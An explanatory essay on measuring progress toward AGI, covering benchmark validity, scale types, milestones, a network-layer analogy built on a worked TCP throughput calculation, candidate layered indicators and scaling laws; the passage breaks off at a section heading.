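# Proxy metrics for progress toward artificial general intelligence, from single benchmarks to layer-by-layer indicators

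## What AGI progress means and what a measurement can say about it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches people across a broad range of cognitive work. Definitions differ over how broad the range has to be and over what counts as a match. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework from Google DeepMind. It caught on with researchers who felt that their field had shrunk to single tasks such as chess, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

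The term AGI now appears mostly in claims about progress. A developer releases a model that scores higher than the last one, and somebody asks how much closer AGI is. Nobody can answer from the score alone, because the answer depends on what the person asking means by AGI and on what kind of number the score is.

### Three targets

Burnell and colleagues use "AGI" to mean a system with all the cognitive capabilities people have, from perception and memory to social understanding. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Scientific American, instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A third approach is to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills on tasks it has not met before. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, takes this view, and *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial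 General Intelligence* (2026) adopts it.

A model can progress toward one AGI target without progressing toward another. If a developer trains it on ten times as many ledgers and it becomes a better bookkeeper, it has moved toward doing economically valuable work but may not learn any more efficiently. The abilities themselves can also conflict. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that young children learn fast and flexibly and, for related reasons, plan badly. She concludes that general intelligence does not exist, in machines or in people. Even if it does exist, a claim of progress toward AGI is incomplete without a stated target.

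### Proxies, reliability and construct validity

Nobody can measure these targets directly, so people use proxy metrics, which are measurements of something else that stand in for the target. The most common kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) breaks a benchmark into the phenomenon it represents, the task, and the metric. For the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the answer key.

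One way a proxy can fail is by lacking reliability, the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Language models produce their output partly at random, and Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system can perform very differently across attempts at the same task, especially when the task has many steps. The classical idea of reliability also assumes that the object stays the same between measurements, but Perrier (2025) points out in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that an AI system may change internally in ways the tester cannot see. A difference between two scores may therefore come from a noisy test or from a change in the system.

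The other failure is a lack of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) introduced the idea for psychological traits that nobody can observe directly. A test can be perfectly reliable and still lack construct validity. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a school mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to handle by hand. A model could get the same high score on every run and still be poor at arithmetic with large numbers.

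In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) criticizes researchers for routinely reporting benchmark results as if they were capabilities. Kearns argues that users and policymakers care whether a system can do mathematics, rather than how it scores on a particular benchmark, because that ability determines whether it can file a tax return or teach a child. Changing only the names in an arithmetic problem can shift scores drastically, even though the mathematics stays the same, which is good reason to doubt that the scores measure mathematical ability.

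Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it claims to measure. Most articles defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Just 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of most published rankings could not tell whether a rerun would reproduce them.

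### Three kinds of scale

Even if a benchmark passes on both counts, we still need to know what we may do with its numbers. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether human sensation could be measured, and its 19 members still disagreed when they issued their final report in 1940. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed resolving the problem by asking, for any scale, how far one can change the numbers without losing information about the things measured. This approach is still in use.

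An ordinal scale records only order, so you can change its numbers in any way that preserves the order. The hardness scale for minerals runs from 1 to 10, but it would work just as well with labels such as 1, 5 and 900, as long as harder minerals kept higher numbers. On an interval scale, you can only multiply by a positive constant and add any constant (x′ = ax + b), as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. On a ratio scale, you can only multiply by a positive constant (x′ = ax), because adding a constant would move the scale's true zero.

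For example, an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes, because the Celsius zero is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit the readings are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6. In kelvins, which start at absolute zero, they are roughly 333 and 303, so the hotter object is about 10% hotter. Ratios of differences, however, are the same on all three scales. A rise from 20 to 30 °C is half a rise from 100 to 120 °C in any of these units, because the added constant cancels and the multiplier affects both rises equally.

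Perrier sorts AI measurements in the same way:

| Scale | Harmless changes | Physical example | AI example | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any that keeps the order | mineral hardness | place on a leaderboard | A ranks above B |
| Interval | x′ = ax + b | degrees Celsius | a hypothetical capability score from a statistical model | this gain was larger than the last |
| Ratio | x′ = ax | kelvins | training time, energy use | A used twice as much as B |

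The number of correct answers on a school exam is on a ratio scale, because zero correct is a true zero, but the ability behind it is not. If Ann gets 6 out of 10 and Ben gets 4, Ann has 50% more correct answers, which does not mean she is 50% better at maths. If the teacher adds ten easy questions that both can answer, the scores become 16 and 14, and Ann's lead shrinks to 14%. If the teacher instead adds two questions that Ann can answer and Ben can't, the scores become 8 and 4, and Ann looks twice as good. Ann stays ahead in both cases, but the size of her lead changes even though neither pupil's ability does.

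### From the score to the thing that matters

The exam involves two inferences that people often treat as one. The first is from the score to how well the pupil answers questions of this sort. The second is from that ability to what the teacher cares about, which is being good at maths. The essay *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that this two-step structure is central to the trouble with graphs of AI progress. Poor reliability weakens the first inference, and poor construct validity weakens the second.

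A score can help rank models even when the links between it and the thing cared about are weak. If both links are positive correlations and their errors are independent, the higher scorer is more likely than not to be the better model. The two correlations then multiply, so two links of 0.7 give a correlation ρ of 0.49 between the score and the thing cared about. For normally distributed quantities, the chance that the higher scorer in a random pair is better is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is about 66% here and about 80% with two links of 0.9. That makes the score useful for judging which of two models is better, but it can mislead if the errors are connected, for example because a developer trained one of the models on the test questions.

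Claims about how much better one system is than another need a much closer link between the measurement and the ability being measured. Lewis notes that someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is, quibbles aside, about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because the timed run is nearly the same thing as being fast. Running speed also helps a footballer, but we can't infer from sprint times that one player is twice as good as another. Most AI benchmarks are like sprint times in football, because they measure something related to the ability of interest but not how much of it a system has.

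Whether progress appears to be accelerating can depend on how a benchmark is scored. If four hypothetical models, released a year apart, score 20, 30, 40 and 50, progress looks steady. Squaring the scores gives 400, 900, 1,600 and 2,500, with gains of 500, 700 and 900, so progress appears to speed up. Taking square roots instead gives gains of about 1.0, 0.85 and 0.75, so it appears to slow down. All three versions rank the models identically. Unless there is an independent reason to think that one version is proportional to real ability, the shape of the curve can't show whether ability is growing faster or slower.

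Describing a system as "halfway to AGI" requires a scale with a true zero, a known endpoint, and equal steps between them. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) gave GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of 57% relative to a well-educated adult. These scores are shares of the points on a list of abilities. The 57% does not establish that GPT-5 is just over halfway to AGI, because the remaining points could be much harder to gain than the earlier ones.

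*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) discusses scales built on familiar reference points, such as the freezing and boiling of water. Human performance is the obvious candidate for AI, but a human baseline belongs to one test and loses most of its use once researchers replace that test with a harder one. Fixed points also don't determine how to measure the values between them. In the 1890s the physicist Ernst Mach noted that thermometer fluids expand at different and nonlinearly related rates, so two thermometers that agree at freezing and boiling can disagree about the halfway point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mach held that there is no fact about which fluid expands evenly until people choose a standard one.

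### The y-axis problem

Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, explains how the choice of tasks distorts benchmark scores. A typical benchmark is a mixed set of tasks, and its score is the fraction completed. Whoever picks the tasks also decides, usually unintentionally, how many points each range of ability is worth. Suppose a true scale of ability from 0 to 10 existed, and 60 of a benchmark's 100 tasks fell between 4 and 5. A model that improved from 4 to 5 would gain 60 points, while improving from 5 to 10 could add at most 40. Models improving at a steady rate would appear to stall, jump and stall again. Nobody knows how a real benchmark's tasks are distributed across such a scale, so the distortion can't be corrected.

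Her example is FrontierMath, a set of 300 problems that are hard for people. A 20-point gain means a model solved 60 more of them. This could reflect a real acceleration in mathematical ability, or the 60 problems could be similar and all require one skill that the model previously lacked. The score is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at which problems the model solved.

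It can even be unclear which of two systems is more capable. Lizka describes two Google models, one of which seemed to solve around 40% of FrontierMath's lower tiers and 20% of its hardest tier, while the other solved 60% and 5%, so neither is clearly better at mathematics. Perrier makes the general point that if A beats B on some tasks and loses on others, "at least as capable as" may not put all systems in a single order, and then there is no single scale for a score to measure. In that case, an accurate report would give a profile of several scores.

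The two essays disagree about natural units. Lizka is more comfortable with quantities such as an AI agent's profits, how much faster people work with AI help, or the length of task a model can finish. Lewis replies, in effect, that a good measure of a related quantity still doesn't measure the intended one, since halving your reaction time does not make you twice as clever. Much of this disagreement goes away once it is clear what is being measured. Money and hours measure economically valuable work almost directly, and Lewis too ends up judging economic indicators the least bad summary, but nobody has a comparable unit for cognitive breadth.

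One statistical reply to this line of argument is to infer ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers, using models in which a fixed step in ability changes the odds of success by a fixed factor. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that some experts take the resulting units seriously, while others object that any order-preserving transformation of the inferred abilities gives an equally valid model.

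Stevens gave a more practical reply, conceding that psychologists often got fruitful results by averaging ordinal scores, even though this broke his rules. The averages are wrong only to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Lewis similarly concedes that people can often put gaps in a rough order without a unit. For example, the drop in democracy from the United States to North Korea is plainly bigger than the one from Iceland to the United States. So "this release was a much bigger step than the last" can be a sensible judgment, even if we can't use a graph to show that the step was "2.3 times bigger".

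### Milestones

Another way to avoid the problem of units is to use milestones instead of amounts, specifying in advance that AI will have reached a certain point when a system does X. Newman (2023), in *Toward Better AI Milestones*, sets four conditions for a good milestone. It should be clearly defined and easy to evaluate, and it should indicate real impact on the economy and society. It should also bear directly on the question of interest, rather than on an easier proxy. Finally, it should not admit degenerate solutions, which satisfy the milestone's wording but miss its point.

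Newman uses the bar exam as an example of a failed proxy. The exam is clear and sounds important, but GPT-4 could pass it in 2023 while lacking much of what practising law requires, such as memory, reliable extended reasoning and the habit of sticking to known facts. The exam is a reasonable proxy for people because a person who can pass it usually has those other abilities too. Nothing guarantees the same for a system trained on a vast library of text. Mitchell similarly argues in Scientific American that a machine's score on such a test does not mean it can do what a person with that score could do.

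An older problem is that a program can meet a milestone with a degenerate solution, without having the ability the milestone was meant to test. "First book written by a computer" might seem to test machine creativity, but a simple program called Racter met it in 1984 with a volume of near-nonsense that sold as a curiosity. Newman therefore leans toward real tasks with money at stake, but these raise a new problem. One possible metric is the share of open requests on public software projects that an AI can resolve. As AI improves, it clears the requests it can handle, leaving only those it can't, so the measured share stays near zero however good the systems get. Counting the requests AI has already closed avoids this, but the count lags behind AI progress and can't be used to assess a particular new model.

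Newman judged that only two of his candidates met all four conditions: acing the Putnam, a notoriously hard mathematics competition for undergraduates, and doing the laundry in a stranger's house. The laundry is the stronger candidate because the Putnam is an exam with short, self-contained questions. As with the bar exam and legal work, it is unclear whether a top score carries over to mathematical research.

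## Dividing an AI system into layers and giving each an indicator

Benchmarks and milestones both treat an AI system as a single object and judge it by its output. Computer network engineers instead describe a network as a stack of layers, from the cable at the bottom to the video call at the top, and measure something different at each. Several researchers have proposed doing the same for AI. The network case is worth working through first because measurements at one layer can be used to calculate those at another. For example, an engineer can use the errors on a cable to calculate how fast a file will download.

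### Layers in a computer network

Each layer of a network does a job for the layer above it and hides the details. A web browser works the same way over Wi-Fi as over optical fibre, and the fibre carries a web page the same way as a phone call. Machines at the same layer exchange data using a shared set of rules, called a protocol.

Networking courses usually teach the seven-layer Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) model. The Internet runs on a simpler arrangement called TCP/IP, named after its two main protocols, which textbooks usually draw with four layers. The Internet Protocol (IP) carries packets, small blocks of data, from one network to the next, and may lose some on the way. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) detects the gaps and resends the missing data, so the receiving program gets a complete file.

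| OSI layer | Its job | TCP/IP layer | Typical indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7. Application | serves the user's program, such as a web page or a call | Application | call quality as users perceive it |
| 6. Presentation | converts between data formats | Application | rarely measured on its own |
| 5. Session | opens, manages and closes an exchange | Application | rarely measured on its own |
| 4. Transport | delivers data between two programs | Transport | throughput |
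| 3. Network | finds a route across several networks | Internet | packet loss, delay |
| 2. Data link | moves data across a single link | Link | share of damaged frames |
| 1. Physical | turns bits into electrical, light or radio signals | Link | bit error rate |

The bit error rate is the share of bits that arrive flipped, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Packet loss is the share of packets that never arrive intact, delay is how long a packet takes, and throughput is the amount of data that gets through per second. No instrument measures perceived call quality directly, so telephone companies traditionally asked panels of listeners to rate calls from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent) and took the average. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, publishes a formula that estimates this rating from lower-layer measurements such as delay and packet loss.

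### From flipped bits to a slow download

Suppose a link flips one bit in a million at random and carries packets of 12,000 bits, or 1,500 bytes. One flipped bit spoils a packet, because the receiver checks each packet for errors and throws away any that fail. A packet therefore survives only if all 12,000 of its bits do:

loss = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^12,000 ≈ 0.0119

So the link loses about 1.2% of its packets, which slows downloads by far more than 1.2% because TCP slows down whenever it detects a loss. TCP limits how many packets it may have in transit at once, and this limit is called the window. It raises the window by one packet after each round trip without a loss and halves it when it detects a loss, which usually means that the network is overloaded. *The Macroscopic Behavior of the TCP Congestion Avoidance Algorithm* (Mathis, Semke and colleagues, 1997) calculates the resulting speed.

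Their simple derivation spaces the losses evenly, one for every 1/p packets, where p is the loss rate. The window then climbs from W/2 to W, drops back to W/2 and starts again, which makes a sawtooth on a graph. Each climb takes W/2 round trips and averages 3W/4 packets per round trip, so one cycle delivers 3W²/8 packets. Setting that equal to 1/p gives W = √(8/3p), and dividing the data in a cycle by the time it takes gives

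rate = (segment size / round-trip time) × 1.22/√p

where 1.22 is the square root of 3/2. The segment is the part of the packet that holds the user's data, here 1,460 bytes after 40 bytes of addressing and control information. With a round trip of 100 milliseconds, one segment per round trip comes to 116,800 bits per second. Multiplying by 1.22/√0.0119, or about 11.2, gives roughly 1.3 Mbit/s. In terms of the sawtooth, the window climbs from about 7.5 packets to 15 and delivers 84 packets every three quarters of a second.

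The formula doesn't include the link's capacity. As long as the link can carry more than 1.3 Mbit/s, a customer who upgrades to a faster one with the same error rate and delay gains no speed on a single download. Reducing bit errors helps, but speed grows only with the square root of the reduction, so a hundredfold reduction makes the download ten times faster, about 13 Mbit/s. Mathis and colleagues were looking for this sort of relationship between the performance a user sees and the figures an Internet provider monitors.

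The estimate of 1.3 Mbit/s uses the constant 1.22, which applies when losses are evenly spaced and the receiver acknowledges every packet. Random losses raise the constant to 1.31. Receivers normally acknowledge only every second packet, which makes the window grow more slowly and lowers the constant to 0.87 for evenly spaced losses and 0.93 for random ones. Across these four cases, the estimate for the same link ranges from 0.93 to 1.40 Mbit/s.

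Mathis and colleagues also tested the formula in simulations with loss rates from 0.003% to 30%. It fitted well when the loss rate was below 1%. At higher rates, TCP often loses several packets in one round trip and has to wait for a timer, so the true speed is lower than predicted. The worked example's loss rate, 1.2%, is slightly above the range where the formula fits well. The formula also overestimates the speed when the sender runs out of data or the receiver can accept only a small window, so Mathis and colleagues suggest using it as an upper bound in many cases.

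The step from bit errors to packet loss also has a weakness, because errors on real links often come in bursts. If the same number of errors arrived in clumps of ten, with each clump spoiling one packet, the loss would drop to about 0.12% and the throughput would rise to about 4.1 Mbit/s, even though the bit error rate would still be one in a million.

Even the inputs need careful definitions. The formula fitted badly when Mathis and colleagues used a round-trip time that left out queueing time, and much better when they used the round-trip time that the connection itself recorded. Newer versions of TCP treat several losses within one round trip as a single signal to slow down, so p has to count those signals rather than lost packets. A network operator's published loss rate may therefore be the wrong value for p, even though it has the right name and unit.

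### Perrier's measurement stack

Perrier proposes a "measurement stack" of five layers for AI. The physical layer, at the bottom, covers chips, voltages and power supply. The systems layer covers the software that runs the hardware, such as operating systems and compilers, and its indicators include latency and throughput. The model layer contains the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The task or behaviour layer covers what the system produces, such as answers and decisions, and how often they are right. At the top, the contextual or emergent layer includes cooperation between several AI systems, reasoning about what other people believe, and alignment with human values.

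The layers are separated because they need different methods of measurement. An engineer can measure power with a calibrated meter, traceable to the international standard units. A trait such as alignment is more like those psychologists study, and testers have to infer it from patterns of behaviour. Perrier calls the first kind of measurement direct and the second derived. The same reading can be either, depending on the question. A meter measures a data centre's energy use directly, but an analyst who uses that figure to estimate how intensively a company trained its latest model is making a derived measurement, which could be wrong.

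Direct access to a layer may also reveal very little about the layers above it. A developer can read every weight in its own model and still be unable to tell from them what the model can do. Perrier points out that outsiders may see only the outputs of a proprietary model, without access to its weights or records of its energy use. They then have to start at the task layer.

Perrier also suggests that anyone reporting a measurement should declare the objects measured, the numbers that represent them, the rule that connects the two, and the changes to the numbers that would preserve their meaning. For energy use, the objects are training runs, the numbers are quantities of zero or more, the rule assigns each run its meter reading, and the change that preserves meaning is a switch of units, such as from kilowatt-hours to joules. This is harder to do for a claim like "this system is more cooperative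 than that one". It isn't clear whether the objects are models, pairs of models or whole groups of them in a particular setting, and the numbers can't represent anything until someone decides. Perrier acknowledges that formal definitions at the top layer "remain in flux".

The stack is a sketch, which Perrier describes as incomplete and with some overlaps. Perrier's goal is a theory of AI measurement with principles for combining the measures at one layer with those at the next, but the proposal does not yet supply those principles and includes no data.

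### Other ways to cut the stack

Two other proposals copied OSI more closely, including its use of seven layers. *The Emerging Artificial Intelligence Protocol for Hierarchical Framework* (Wu and Bouvry, 2023) has bit, data, information, knowledge, intelligence, wisdom and belief layers. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (Liang, 2025) has physical, link, neural network, context, agent, orchestrator and application layers. The two lists have almost nothing in common, so the number seven probably came from OSI rather than from natural levels in AI.

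Wu and Bouvry attach an equation to each layer, so their scheme looks more quantitative. For bits and data they use entropy, the standard measure of a message's uncertainty. For intelligence they borrow a formula in which a force pushes a system toward states that leave many futures open. In their equation for wisdom, the squared error of a crowd's average guess equals the average squared error of its members' guesses minus the variance of those guesses. This holds for any set of numbers, including random ones, so satisfying it is not evidence of wisdom.

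Wu and Bouvry tried out their scheme with a text-mining exercise. They took 36 papers about trustworthy AI, counted the most frequent words, and used correlations between papers to pick five to read closely. This correlation step represented the knowledge layer. For the intelligence layer, they read the papers themselves, on the grounds that a machine would not understand the contents. They then repeated the selection with 324 papers in nine clusters to illustrate wisdom. They report no values for intelligence, wisdom or belief, and they compared documents rather than AI systems, so they did not produce an indicator that could show whether one AI system is more advanced than another.

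Liang, who works at the chip company MediaTek, divides up the technology instead. The physical layer holds the chips, the link layer joins them into clusters, and the neural network layer holds the model. The context layer holds material supplied to the model while it runs, such as a prompt or a document. Agents use the model to pursue tasks with tools, an orchestrator assigns work among the agents, and applications deliver the result to users. The framework shows clearly where a given product or research project belongs. Liang offers it as a conceptual framework for analysing how AI computing has evolved, a more modest purpose than measuring progress.

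Established metrics exist for the layers that concern energy and money. *A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (He, 2025) arranges them in six layers: the electricity grid, the data centre building, the computing hardware, the connections between machines, the software that runs the model, and the economics of the service. One such metric is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a data centre uses divided by the energy that reaches its computers. The paper calls the metrics of different layers "fundamentally incommensurable", because a PUE cannot be converted into, say, calculations per watt.

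The metrics can still be multiplied together, which is part of what He proposes to do with a graph of how they affect each other. Suppose a chip uses 0.5 joules to produce a token, the fragment of text that a language model reads or writes. In a data centre with a PUE of 1.2, the whole building draws 0.6 joules per token. A million tokens then take about 0.17 kilowatt-hours, and if the local grid emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, they cause about 67 grams of emissions. This chain is as sound as the one from bit errors to download speed. But it stops at the token, so the result is the same whether the tokens contain a proof or just the word "the" repeated.

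A few schemes focus on the model itself. *A system of different layers of abstraction for artificial intelligence* (2019) describes five levels, from agency at the top to physical implementation at the bottom, and identifies the signals and computing units at each. *Model Medicine* (2026) borrows from clinical diagnosis and is unusually clear about how developed each of its five layers is. The first has a working tool for scanning a model's internals, and the results predicted how models from three families would respond to instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The second, a classification of behaviour, exists as a design, and the other three are concepts. The tool is for diagnosing individual models and was not designed to track progress toward AGI.

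The most practical list of layers may be one from a commenter on an online forum. It separates the model after initial training, the model after further training, the computing it may use while answering, the software that lets it act as an agent, the extra material and procedures set up for a particular project, and a digital environment rebuilt to suit AI. These are additions to a single system, so a tester can run one benchmark with and without each of them. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* makes a simpler distinction between the model, which it compares to an engine, and the complete product around it. The commenter noted that one could reduce everything to the cost of a run, but that two systems with the same score and cost might still behave differently. The commenter's list has no validated metric, but it is a good guide to what a published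 score should specify.

Nobody seems to have built and tested a full set of AGI indicators with one for each layer yet. Burnell and colleagues organise their indicators by cognitive ability instead, so they measure almost entirely at the task layer.

### Candidate indicators

Quantities people already measure can still form a provisional set of indicators. The table follows Perrier's five layers and adds the economy, because many claims about AGI concern the work AI can do.

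| Layer | Candidate indicator | Unit | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | energy per token produced | joules | whether the tokens are of any use |
| Systems | response time; output speed | milliseconds; tokens per second | whether a fast answer is a correct one |
| Model | prediction loss on text outside the training data | bits per byte | what the model can do with its predictions |
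| Task | success rate in a stated test setup | percent of one benchmark's tasks | abilities the benchmark does not test; how hard the missing points are |
| Contextual | success of a group of AI agents on a shared job | none agreed | whether the agents cooperated or one did all the work |
| Economy | paid work completed | dollars | abilities that nobody pays for; changes in price |

Prediction loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. Developers watch it throughout training. It is the only indicator in the table that describes the model fairly directly and has a usable unit.

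Going down the table, the indicators become roughly more relevant to general intelligence but harder to measure. Energy and response time are easy to measure precisely but have little to do with general intelligence. Success in a group is much closer to what people mean by the term, but much harder to measure. A developer can truthfully report precisely measured improvements in the first three rows while its model's range of abilities stays the same. Someone judging a claim therefore needs to establish first which row the evidence comes from. The claim "Our new system is 40% more efficient" belongs at the top of the table and needs much more evidence before it supports a conclusion about AGI.

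The test setup in the task row also has a large effect on what the indicator measures. Suppose one company tests a bare model and another tests a model with a search tool, a code interpreter and ten attempts per question. Both will report a percentage on the same benchmark, but the percentages will measure different things, much as the two definitions of packet loss do.

### Interfaces, units and formulas

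The network calculation depends on stable interfaces between layers, shared units, and known formulas that lead from one layer to another. AI systems meet these conditions to different degrees.

An interface is the form in which one layer passes its results to the next. On the Internet, the central interface is the IP packet. *The OSI Deprogrammer* (2024), a post on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific Internet registry, describes IP as the narrow waist of an hourglass, a simple form that everything else connects to. Programs above IP don't have to change when somebody installs a new kind of cable beneath it.

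The nearest equivalent in AI is the token, which Liang treats as the basic unit of AI computing. A company can move a model to new chips without changing the text that goes in and comes out. At a higher layer, Liang mentions several protocols under development for connecting agents to tools and to each other, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's A2A. These standardise the messages, but two agents that accept the same messages are not interchangeable the way two cables are. If a company replaces the model inside an agent, it may have to rewrite the instructions that worked with the old one.

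The layers also interact more than a simple diagram suggests. Liang notes that a model's output tokens can become part of its context and influence what it produces next. A long answer therefore depends on both the model and the context it has built up, and an early mistake can spoil a later step that the model could have done correctly in isolation. The two layers are difficult to score separately because each keeps changing the other's input.

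At the bottom of the stack, energy can be measured in joules, which are the same in every data centre. At the model layer, losses per token are not directly comparable, because developers cut text into tokens in different ways, but dividing by bytes of text solves this. For example, two models might both have a loss of 2.0 nats (natural-logarithm units) per token. If the first model's tokens average four bytes and the second's average five, their losses are about 0.72 and 0.58 bits per byte, so the second predicts text better. The task layer has no such conversion, because a percentage point on one benchmark has no fixed value on another. Cooperation and alignment do not yet have units of measurement.

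The analogy is weakest for formulas. Mathis and colleagues could derive theirs with a page of algebra because people had designed the process it describes. TCP's programmers chose to add one packet per round trip and to halve the window after a packet is lost, and the square root in the formula follows from those choices. A language model's weights are found by training, so researchers have to discover by experiment how they produce its behaviour, and there may be no rule simple enough to write down. The best-known results so far are scaling laws, which are curves fitted to past training runs that predict how a model's loss falls as developers add computing power, data and parameters. These laws connect the bottom of the stack to the model layer, but researchers have to test separately whether lower loss leads to success on a particular task.

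Even a formula that people can derive may not last. Mathis and Mahdavi, two of the formula's original authors, write in *Deprecating The TCP Macroscopic Model* that it "will be completely obsolete soon" because of BBR, a newer method of controlling TCP's speed. According to *BBR Congestion Control* (2024), a draft from the IETF, the body that writes Internet standards, BBR uses recent measurements of delivery rate, round-trip time and loss to build a model of the path, and sets its speed from that. The draft reports substantially higher throughput than older methods on paths with random losses, like the one in the worked example. The same link with the same bit errors could thus deliver well over 1.3 Mbit/s if someone changed the software that sets TCP's speed.

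AI developers change their methods far more often than the Internet has changed TCP. A curve that relates prediction loss to test scores for one generation of models could fail for the next if developers have changed the training. Anyone who uses such a curve should at least know which models it came from.

### The case against counting layers, and the case for having them

Network engineers have long complained about OSI's seven layers. An APNIC post argues that the model has too few lower layers, since Ethernet, the standard for wired local networks, has three of its own, and too many upper layers, since nothing in the Internet's design corresponds to the session and presentation layers. It attributes OSI's survival mainly to Cisco, the network equipment maker, whose professional certificates require engineers to learn the model.

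Tunnelling also complicates the layering. A tunnel wraps one network's packets inside another's, for example to connect two offices privately over the public Internet. The whole stack then repeats, and engineers end up referring to "Layer 2.5". APNIC would prefer that they name the specific protocol. The post also argues for a set of modules that designers can combine as needed, rather than a fixed stack, because some applications share intermediate layers that others never use.

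Some of the people who built the early networks criticize the model more bluntly. Steve Crocker helped design the first protocols for the Arpanet, the Internet's predecessor, and his group expected others to add layers, skip them or build around them. In a message reproduced in *A comment on the seven layer model* (Goodfellow, 2025), Crocker says he "nearly fell over laughing" when he learned that OSI had settled on exactly seven. He still considers the model useful, though incomplete. Jack Haverty, another Arpanet veteran in the same exchange, thinks it did harm. In his view, it came from telephony, with a person at one end using a program at the other, and it slowed work on networks in which computers would mostly interact with each other.

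Haverty's objection applies to AI with some force. A stack that ends in "task" and "application" works well when a person asks a question and gets an answer, but less well when one agent hands part of a job to a second agent, which calls a third model to check the result. The second agent's application layer is another tool for the first agent, so a fixed list of layers would have to put the same agent on two levels at once.

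Touch (2025) argues in *A comment on the seven layer model* that network layers exist only relative to each other. When one network runs over another, the lower one serves as a link to the upper one, whatever layer number a textbook gives it. Touch sees "real utility in layering" and in how the layers relate to each other, but none in fixing their number. Applied to AI, this would mean that a tester states what the system under test relies on and what relies on it, without having to decide whether agents belong on the fifth or sixth layer.

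Layering in this looser sense has two advantages. First, as Perrier points out, each layer can be measured by a method that suits it, such as a power meter for chips and a set of test questions for reasoning. A single method for the whole system would suit neither. Second, separate measurements help to locate faults. In the worked example, bit errors account for a packet loss of 1.2%. If an engineer measures 5% instead, and the errors are scattered at random, most of the loss must have another cause, such as an overloaded router, and replacing the cable will not fix that part.

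The same reasoning can work for AI without any theory of intelligence. Suppose an agent's success rate on software tasks fell from 60% last month to 45% this month, while the share of runs that ended because the server took too long rose from 2% to 17%. Last month, the agent succeeded on about 61% of the runs it finished. If timeouts strike tasks at random, the same rate on the 83% of runs it finished this month would give an overall success rate of about 51%. The slow server therefore explains about nine of the fifteen missing points, and the engineers should look elsewhere for the cause of the other six, perhaps in a revised prompt or a model update. The agent now succeeds on about 54% of the runs it finishes, so cutting timeouts back to 2% would by itself raise its overall success rate to about 53%. If the company reported only the overall rate, this repair would look like an eight-point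 gain in ability.

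## Testing whether a gain at one layer appears at the next

A run that times out counts as a failure, so the effect of a slow server on an agent's success rate is easy to calculate. The links that matter most for claims about AGI are harder to calculate. A developer uses computing power to train a model, which lowers its prediction loss. Lower loss should raise benchmark scores, and a model with higher scores should be able to finish longer tasks. The evidence for each of these links is weaker than for the one before it.

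### From training compute to prediction loss

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 nats if p is 50% and 1.39 nats if p is 25%. The prediction loss is the average over a large sample of text outside the training data. At a prediction loss of 2.0, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens is about 13.5%. At 1.9, it is about 15%.

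Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the loss falls smoothly, along power laws, as developers scale up training. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) fitted a formula that many researchers still use:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers estimate the five constants from past runs. E is the loss that would remain after unlimited training, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow.

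The two teams' fits led to different advice. Given ten times the computing power, Kaplan's team would have made the model about 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's team would have increased both by about the same factor, roughly 3.2. Their rule of about 20 tokens per parameter became a common reference point. So even at this link, fitting a curve closely to past runs did not guarantee a good choice of model size and amount of text for the next run.

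The formula also implies diminishing returns. Suppose E is 1.7, the rest of the loss is 0.5, and each tenfold increase in compute cuts the latter by 30%. The loss then falls from 2.20 to 2.05, then 1.95, then 1.87. Whether the last drop matters less than the first depends on what the model can do at each loss, which the formula doesn't cover.

Scaling laws can, however, forecast loss very accurately. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a set of open models that the Marin team built to test such forecasts. The largest has 25 billion parameters and took 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOPs, single steps of arithmetic) to train. The team registered its forecast in advance, using 1/300 of the compute of the run itself, and came within 0.2% of the final loss. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling with Collapse* that the path to the final loss is also predictable. After a simple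 rescaling, the loss curves of models of different sizes fall onto one shared curve.

### From prediction loss to benchmark accuracy

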